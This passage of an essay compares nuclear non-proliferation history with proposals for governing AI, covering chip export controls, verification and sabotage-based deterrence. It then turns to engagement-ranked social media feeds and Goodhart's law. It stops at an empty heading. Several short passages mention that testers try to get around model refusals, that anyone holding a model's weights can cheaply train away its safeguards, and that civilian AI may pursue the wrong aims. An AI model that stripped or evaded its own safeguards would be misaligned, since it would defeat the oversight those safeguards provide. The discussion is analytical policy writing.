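Two steps in the handling of reactor fuel cause most of the difficulty in separating peaceful from military use. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Most power stations need between 3 and 5 percent and bomb designers want about 90, but most of the effort goes into the first few percent. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. To reach 4.5 percent, a plant must remove about 118 of the other 139 atoms. To go on to 90 percent, it must remove only about 21 more. Measured in the unit engineers use for separation effort, a plant has done roughly three-quarters of the work of making bomb material by the time its uranium is fit for a power station. At 20 percent, which some research reactors use, it has done over nine-tenths. At 60 percent, the level Iran had reached before Israel and the United States bombed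 its enrichment plants in June 2025, it has done about 98 percent.

The second step is reprocessing, in which workers chop up used fuel, dissolve it in acid and chemically separate the plutonium. France makes new reactor fuel from this plutonium, but a government could also use it in bombs. Fuel that has spent years in a power reactor contains a lot of plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons and makes a bomb harder to design, though not impossible. Fuel removed after a few weeks or months contains much less, so a reactor's refuelling schedule is a clue to whether its owner wants plutonium for bombs.

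Careful accounting cannot rule out theft or diversion of plutonium. A large reprocessing plant can handle about eight tonnes of it a year, so even measuring the flow to within 1 percent leaves an uncertainty of 80 kilograms. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. A power reactor without such a plant is less worrying, because its owner can buy fuel abroad and leave the plutonium unseparated in the used fuel. The most useful dividing line is therefore between reactors and fuel plants, but it works only if countries that want electricity agree to do without the plants.

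### The plan for international ownership

Lilienthal's group rejected a system in which every country would promise not to build bombs and would admit inspectors. They cited an estimate that guarding a single enrichment plant of the wartime type would take 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The group thought that able people would not want the job, and that inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they were watching. They also thought each country would suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

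*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Under ordinary inspection, the report explained, someone has to show that a mine or reactor serves a military purpose. If only the agency may run such mines and reactors, a government that opens a mine has broken the rules whatever it says the uranium is for. The agency would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

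Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" material that was supposed to be useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that denaturing was not technically possible, though people believed then that it was. An enrichment plant can undo the dilution of uranium, and mixing in other isotopes of plutonium does not reliably make plutonium unusable in a bomb.

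President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan substantially. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered a few days later with a plan of his own.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The agency owns and runs them | The agency runs the dangerous plants; private companies mine and refine | Governments keep them |
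| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the agency exists | Given up late, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
| Violations | Any unauthorised mine or plant is a warning signal | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes its own citizens; the veto stays |

Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. Gromyko wanted the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

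The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *international control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. Baruch had insisted above all on abolishing the veto for atomic matters. This was a poor choice, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and they could decide that without a UN vote.

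Stalin would probably have refused any version of the Baruch Plan. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he followed the negotiations closely and in November 1946 approved a Soviet proposal for international inspection. But he had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American support was also weak. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost hope in the plan and was negotiating for propaganda. They also doubt that any inspection could have been thorough enough for the United States without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Probably no design would have succeeded in 1946, so the plan's failure is poor evidence against international ownership.

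### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

After the Soviet Union had built its own bombs, Eisenhower (1953) proposed in *Atoms for Peace* that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. He said one of the plan's virtues was that it could start without the suspicions that worldwide inspection would arouse. Lilienthal's group had wanted to keep dangerous activities out of national hands, whereas Eisenhower wanted to help more nations take up nuclear energy.

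The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and uses accounts, seals, cameras and visits to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The great powers never gave it much material to distribute. Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower wanted to share the technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development respectable, draw attention away from its military uses and shape the postwar order.

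India's weapons programme grew out of this kind of help. According to the Nuclear Museum, Canada agreed in 1955 to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it under Atoms for Peace. The reactor started up in July 1960. India promised to use it for peaceful purposes, but its suppliers had few means of checking. India also had a reprocessing plant at the same site in Trombay, near Bombay. Firstpost, drawing on declassified American documents, reports an estimate that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, about twice the amount in the Nagasaki bomb.

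The two governments disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. Indian officials said they were free to use the plutonium in a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The claim had some basis, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both experimented with nuclear explosions for digging and mining. But in 1970 the State Department told India that such an explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test and would violate their agreements. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, an American cable about the test, Schneider recalled this warning and cited a 1972 Canadian opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and explain the loss as scrap.

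India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called the test peaceful. American officials were surprised, although their own intelligence estimate in August 1972 had put the chances that India had decided to test at "roughly even". The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) shows that President Nixon's White House was preoccupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union and gave the Indian programme little attention. Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment after the test, and the Soviet Union replaced it as a supplier. The promise of peaceful use was weak because the parties disagreed about its meaning, nobody was checking closely, and a rival supplier weakened the penalty.

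### The treaty and its inspectors

India had refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so it had not broken the treaty. The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members promise to accept IAEA inspection and not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they may share in peaceful nuclear technology. The five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

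In Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, compares the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a "white picket fence". France, China and several countries with weapons programmes had not joined. India's 1974 nuclear test persuaded governments to strengthen the treaty. The main nuclear exporters agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under inspection, and formed a group to coordinate their rules. The treaty's membership rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975 and is now 191.

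At first, inspectors mainly checked the materials and sites that each country declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up a voluntary Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access. About 140 countries had it in force when Robichaud wrote in 2023. A country can comply fully with the treaty and still build enrichment and reprocessing plants that bring it very close to having a bomb. Inspectors then have to judge what its government intends, a problem Lilienthal's group had tried to avoid.

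The treaty's members still disagree about most of this. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reported that their May 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

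### Whether civil programmes lead to bombs

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a general pattern beyond India's case, using more than 2,000 agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civil help makes a bomb cheaper and trains the people who could build it.

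Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He accepts that such programmes increase a country's technical ability to build weapons, but argues that two political effects counteract this. The programmes attract attention, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and they give a country more to lose from sanctions. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea gave up plans to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to withhold support for Korean power reactors.

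Fuhrmann counted agreements to provide help, including research reactors and training, while Miller looked at programmes to produce electricity. CIRUS, for example, produced plutonium for a bomb but no electricity. Both studies rest on few cases, since only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek civil help as a cover, which would make the help look more like a cause than it was.

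Together, the studies suggest that the kind of technology matters more than whether a country has a civil programme. A power station that depends on imported fuel does little to help a country build a bomb, and it gives foreign governments some influence. A research reactor with its own reprocessing plant is much more dangerous. A general ban on nuclear exports would have treated the two alike and removed the influence that worked on South Korea.

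### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight that might acquire them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa dismantled the six weapons it built. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea.

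Forecasters at the time mostly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. The forecasters overestimated how many countries would want a bomb, but they were roughly right about how many could build one, since about two dozen still keep some of the means to do so.

Some historians and political scientists credit this restraint to the superpowers, which protected their allies and pressed them not to build nuclear weapons. Others point to export controls, sanctions and the threat of attacks like Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks all of these mattered, but that a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more. A simpler explanation is that most governments had no use for the bomb.

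The treaty's 191 members are weak evidence for the norm, because countries that don't want a bomb lose little by signing. The best evidence comes from countries that had the ability and a motive to build one. South Korea and Taiwan faced serious threats, began work towards weapons and stopped under American pressure, which supports the first explanation. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite pressure and export controls, so a determined government can overcome both. Controls seem to have worked mainly by making a bomb harder to build for undecided governments and by giving other countries time to dissuade them. The treaty also helped by letting those governments show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb.

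### Whether AI has a dangerous part to separate

Enrichment and reprocessing at least gave treaty negotiators specific activities to argue about. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI offers nothing comparable. A model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no separate "mode" contains the harmful ability. By contrast, they see hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear technology.

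Like electricity, AI is also a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across most of the economy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Most countries could do without enrichment plants without losing much, but few would choose to do without advanced AI. Rules strict enough to prevent every harmful use of AI would also prevent many useful ones.

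Röhrlich objects that governments negotiated the lines between peaceful and military nuclear use rather than finding them in the technology. In her account, most proliferation crises have been disputes about where those lines lie, and the rules that survived were the ones states would accept. Her account fits the record better. Klyman and Piliero say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses fuel for its power stations. India and the United States could not agree on whether a nuclear explosion was peaceful.

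Nuclear negotiators could base their agreements on things inspectors can measure. If governments permit uranium enrichment to 5 percent but forbid it to 90, a laboratory can test a sample to determine which it is. If they permitted AI to help with medicine but not with nerve agents, no instrument could measure compliance so clearly. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can try to get around the refusals, but even if the testers fail, someone else may succeed.

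AI is even harder to control because models can be copied. A thief who copies a model's weights, unlike one who steals plutonium, leaves the owner with nothing missing. Klyman and Piliero note that anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards through further training. They wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones.

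### Chips as a chokepoint

Restricting the spread of a finished model may come too late, so many proposals focus on the advanced chips that developers need to train one. These chips are a chokepoint, a scarce input through which governments can control a technology. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) argues that governments can track these chips much as they track weapons-grade uranium.

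A rough calculation suggests that chip controls can do much more to limit who trains the largest models than who uses them. Suppose training a leading model takes 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. Each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so the developer needs about 145,000 chips to finish training in that time. With cooling, the chips use around 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Running a single copy of the finished model might take a few dozen chips or fewer.

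| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it | Countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants | A few companies, chiefly TSMC | Many developers, and anyone who copies a file |
| Civilian demand | Small for bomb-grade material | Very large | Very large |
| How outsiders can find it | Radiation and samples | Sales records and electricity use | Hardly at all |
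| What a theft leaves behind | A gap in the accounts | A gap in the accounts | The original, intact |

The United States restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Nvidia, the leading designer, made weaker chips that complied, and smugglers supplied stronger ones. In January 2026 the Commerce Department said it would consider sales of the H200 case by case, although the chip is well above the earlier limit. Röhrlich's point about nuclear technology applies here too, since the limit depends on trade and diplomacy as well as on what the chips can do.

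The AI Frontiers commentary argues that chips are not scarce in the way fissile material is. Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up, and better methods can partly make up for weaker chips. In this view, export controls delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. Nuclear export controls also leaked but were still useful, so leaks alone are not a decisive objection to chip controls.

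Improving methods pose a deeper problem for chip controls. Physics dictates that a bomb will always need some kilograms of fissile material, but it does not fix the number of chips a given AI ability requires. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, the training run that took 145,000 chips would take about 4,500 after five years. A government that relied on a fixed limit would then be monitoring the wrong sites, while lowering the limit each year would bring more ordinary businesses under control. Chip controls are best suited to slowing the first developers of a new ability, and governments would need other defences by the time it became cheap to develop.

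### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that most analyses of the IAEA proposal stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the work, the technology changes faster than institutions do, and governments disagree about the danger.

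Robichaud adds that the IAEA can do its job because its members broadly agree on what a safe reactor is and which activities could lead to a bomb. No such agreement exists for AI. The IAEA also checks whether civil material is being diverted to military use, but many AI safety researchers are just as worried about civilian systems that pursue the wrong aims. An agency modeled closely on the IAEA could certify that a system was entirely civilian and still miss this danger.

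The older American plan may be the more useful precedent. Lilienthal's group warned that inspectors cannot look for a method they have never heard of, and wanted the international agency it proposed to do research and run plants itself. An AI agency would similarly need its own researchers and a great deal of computing power. Hatz writes that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the idea of international control on this scale, though they acknowledge how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

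Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal is closer to the NPT. Participating countries would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and together limit other countries' access to essential inputs such as chips. But the rules would favour the countries that already lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable. China would likewise have little reason to join a system that kept its companies in second place.

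### What outsiders could verify

Any agreement between rivals depends on whether each can detect cheating by the other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from a 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The banned SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 but carried different warheads. Inspectors distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads, without dismantling the missiles. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody can yet make a comparable measurement of an AI system, because methods for reading a model's internal workings do not give evidence that all experts would accept.

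Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz discusses, is more hopeful. He argues that if governments focused on hardware and began preparing the methods early, they could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Inspectors could count chips, check that nobody had moved them and estimate the size of a training run from records and electricity use. These checks could show that a company had kept to an agreed limit on computing, but not that its model was safe.

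Fujimoto and Benz mostly answer a different question from Baker. A pause or speed limit would need only the kind of checks Baker describes. A treaty that allowed safe models and banned dangerous ones would need the measurement Fujimoto and Benz say is missing. Governments that want an agreement soon would therefore do better to limit computing than to define a safe model. They would still face the difficulty Zaidi and Dafoe identify in the 1946 negotiations. Inspectors who can see enough of a data centre to reassure a rival may also see enough to steal from it or attack it.

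### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect rivals to restrain one another without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under the proposal, if one country tried to gain lasting dominance by building a superintelligent system, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might escalate from spying and covert interference to bombing data centres. Every government would know this, so none would make the attempt.

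The plan has the advantage of not requiring trust, and it reflects a real incentive, since a government that feared permanent defeat might well attack. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas this plan would require a government to attack first, based on intelligence about a project that had not yet succeeded. American estimates of Germany's bomb programme and of Soviet missiles show how badly such intelligence can fail. Nobody knows what a project on the verge of superintelligence would look like, so a government might strike too late or bomb an ordinary data centre.

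Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor is a closer precedent for sabotaging AI developers than the Cold War standoff. Iraq responded by pursuing a larger and more secret programme, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. Sabotaged AI developers could likewise disperse their chips, hide their work and keep copies of their model weights elsewhere. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

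Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that governments reduce the risk of escalation by making their threats clear and by building data centres away from cities. To make clear threats, governments would need a shared understanding of which projects are intolerable and reliable information about who is running one. Governments that had both would already have much of what they need for a treaty.

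## How feeds ranked for engagement work

Social media companies wanted users to find their services worth returning to, but software choosing the next post can't measure that, so engineers had it predict clicks, comments and viewing time instead. Similarly, people who want an AI treaty often propose limits on computing power because inspectors can measure it but cannot yet measure safety.

### From a thousand posts to one screen

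Facebook (2021) explained its News Feed through an imaginary user called Juan. When Juan opens the app, the software does five things in about a second:

1. It gathers every post that his friends, groups and pages have made since his last visit, along with older ones he missed. The average user has more than 1,000 a day.
2. It applies the company's rules on harmful material, and a simple model cuts the list to about 500.
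3. Larger models estimate the chance that Juan will like each post, comment on it, share it and so on.
4. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It sorts the posts by score, then adjusts the order so that Juan does not get, say, several videos in a row.

The fourth step is a weighted sum, where P is the predicted chance of an action and w is its weight:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(share) × P(share) + …

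The predictions come mostly from past behaviour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the models estimate how similar users engaged with similar posts. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any one person, though they work much better across millions of people. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1 percent of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5 percent.

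The models learn from the data that insults attract comments, so engineers don't have to program that in. But engineers choose the weights, and a weight can decide which post comes first. Suppose the software is ranking two posts for Juan's feed, a friend's photographs of a walk and a post calling supporters of a rival party stupid. He has a 2 percent chance of liking the photographs and a 0.1 percent chance of commenting on them. He has a 0.8 percent chance of liking the insult and a 0.4 percent chance of commenting on it. A like has a weight of 1, and the scores below are multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

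| Weight on a comment | Photographs | Insult | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 + 1 = 21 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Photographs |
| 4 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 8 + 16 = 24 | Tie |
| 30 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 8 + 120 = 128 | Insult |

Juan's tastes are the same in every row. If an engineer raises the weight on comments because conversation seems more valuable than a quick like, the change will also move the insult to the top, which the engineer didn't intend.

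### Goodhart's law

Engagement is a proxy objective, and proxies tend to get worse with use. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Ranking posts by comments can promote annoying posts even if nobody tries to cheat, because people comment on posts that annoy them as well as posts that interest them. If interest and annoyance vary independently and by the same amount from post to post, then on average half of a leading post's advantage in comments comes from annoyance. This does little harm while comments are only a statistic, but software that uses them to pick the top few posts out of a thousand will pick unusually annoying posts along with unusually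 interesting ones. Comments become an even worse measure of interest when people who write posts learn what the software rewards.

### What people do, what they want and what is good for them

Companies that rank by engagement assume that people's behaviour shows what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been right, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how much the guest ate.

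Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and goes on to the next item whenever the last one tempted it. System 2 thinks ahead, but it gets to decide only when system 1 is not tempted. The model counts system 2's preferences as what the user really wants, and it has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
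- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item tempts system 1, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call "moreishness".

The expected length and benefit of a visit are then:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers those the user kept viewing after wanting to stop. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

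| The feed | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: q = 0.9, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More tempting: q = 0.9, p = 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Still more tempting: q = 0.9, p = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| More lasting interest: q = 0.933, p = 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that measures only how long visits last can't tell the last two feeds apart, though one is worthless to the user and the other is better than the starting point. If the company makes the third feed any more tempting, the user quits, after a long period in which engagement only rose.

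The company in this model has no advertisers and wants only to make its users happy, so the problem can arise without greed. The model does not show how common the problem is. Kleinberg and his co-authors also describe a case in which more tempting items are more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. Removing everything tempting would therefore be a mistake. The model may also be too optimistic about users, because it assumes they know what an average visit is worth to them and leave once it is worth nothing.

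Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They compared the posts in each user's "Following" feed, which come from accounts the user chose, with those in the ranked "For You" feed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them, because users engaged more with what they disagreed with. Users may still have wanted to see those posts. Someone who values tradition may want to know what its critics are saying, and the study's senior author, Michael Bernstein, does not want feeds that only agree with people.

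What people want on reflection may still be bad for them or for others. For example, someone may be glad to have read a false story about an election. Companies usually rely on A/B tests, in which they change the feed for a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. These tests can hardly detect such harm, and most are too short to catch slow effects on the users themselves. The Knight essay cites a longer test at Facebook, where sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

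### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the software was maximising clicks. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, he gave the example of someone searching for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might recommend a video with a punch in its thumbnail, but the video would turn out to show a man in his living room talking about the fight. The frustrated viewer would try another video, then another, and YouTube would count each click as a success.

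On 15 March 2012 YouTube began recommending videos based on how much viewing they led to, counting the videos people watched afterwards. Views fell by about 20 percent in a day. One caller told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow felt bad for him, but said the videos were misleading. The average time people spent on each video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95 later in the year, according to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*. In October YouTube extended the change to search results.

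Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, because a video with a misleading thumbnail gains little watch time if viewers leave after ten seconds. It also suited YouTube's business, since people who watch longer see more adverts. But YouTube justified the change to its video makers by saying that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier", an assumption Kleinberg and his co-authors reject. Watch time is close to the length of a visit in their model, and it can rise because viewers are enjoying themselves or because they can't stop.

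Surveys and the thumbs-up button showed more directly what viewers thought, but YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their models on completed views because they had vastly more of them. YouTube has since added surveys, likes and shares to its ranking, according to *What Is YouTube Watch Time?*, a guide from the video analytics firm Tubular Labs.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

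In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. He said that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected users to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on documents that Frances Haugen had copied, reported that the company was also responding to a decline in user activity. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people were posting less about their own lives. Staff never worked out why the numbers had dropped, but feared that users would eventually leave.

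Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same documents, staff put together the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some people received extra likes or comments, to predict how much more those people would post. They settled on these points for the first half of 2018:

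| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report the same scale, except that they give 30 points for accepting an invitation. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

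Many of the people surveyed in the research behind these numbers put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a substantial reshare earned the maximum. The experiments measured what made people post more, which was what the company needed. A condolence and an insult of the same length both earned 30 points, and Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the documents did not mention asking people about the content of the posts and comments.

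The change worked by Facebook's own measures. The fall in comments slowed, and in tests more people used the site each day. Users also found posts shared by close friends more meaningful and trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, but Metz quotes an internal note that it rose. But in surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. That November, a researcher looked at links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks. The researcher compared this to feeding users fast food. Data scientists later found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

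Public criticism focused on the "angry" emoji. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that since 2017 Facebook had given emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" got the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook set out to reward anger. But feeds rank posts against one another, so a post that drew many angry faces could still overtake one that drew only likes. One employee had warned that the weights might favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

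Facebook's staff proposed several repairs over the next three years.

| Proposed change | What Facebook did |
|---|---|
| Remove the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Adopted it for civic and health posts in spring 2020, and more widely in a few countries; Zuckerberg would not extend it if it materially reduced MSI |
| Give less weight to reshares | Cut the weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept a high weight on comments |
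| Give less weight to "angry" | Cut it to 1.5, then to zero in late 2020 |
| Demote posts that surveyed users called "bad for the world" | Adopted a weaker version after the first led people to open the app less often |
| Rely less on predicted comments and shares for political posts | Expanded tests of this in August 2021 |

Facebook was most willing to adopt fixes that barely reduced engagement. After it set the weight on the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). When a fix did reduce activity, the company limited or weakened it. The evidence for this pattern is a handful of cases from leaked documents, but it is what one would expect when staff have to defend each change with engagement figures.

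Some fixes may not have helped much anyway. The Knight essay suggests that cutting the weight on reshares could have backfired, because comments would still have counted heavily and posts that started arguments would have ranked higher relative to other posts. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, explains that Facebook also set no upper limit on a post's score, so halving a harmful post's score made little difference if it was twenty times as high as its competitors' scores.

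### How publishers and politicians adapt

Publishers also watch engagement numbers and change what they post in response. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on animals and self-care. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

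Political parties described the same pressure to Facebook's researchers, who reported on it in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the 2018 change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

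Publishers and parties in several countries made similar complaints, which matched what Facebook's data scientists were finding. This makes the complaints more credible, despite some reasons for doubt. Parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for a tone they had chosen themselves, and Spanish politics was already bitter after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence. Peretti also had a grievance, because BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

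Small differences in engagement can bring much larger audiences, which strengthens the incentive to make engaging posts. The Knight essay estimates that a post 10 percent more engaging than another can eventually reach a hundred times as many people, because the ranking compounds its advantage. On TikTok, the most popular fifth of an account's videos gets 76 percent of the account's views. People who post for a living therefore have good reason to copy whatever did well last time. As early as 2012, some YouTube video makers shortened their videos and others lengthened them, hoping to do better under the site's new ranking.

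A/B tests largely miss this adaptation. If Facebook raises the weight on comments for 1 percent of users, publishers have little reason to change what they write. If it then raises the weight for everyone, publishers adapt, and every user gets angrier posts to choose from. A short test can therefore make a new weight look harmless even though the weight will change what people write over the following year. Reversing the change might not undo the damage quickly, because publishers who did well under it will have grown and others will have shrunk or been sold. The local news site Topix, for example, lost 53 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had a new owner the next year.

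### The companies' case for ranking

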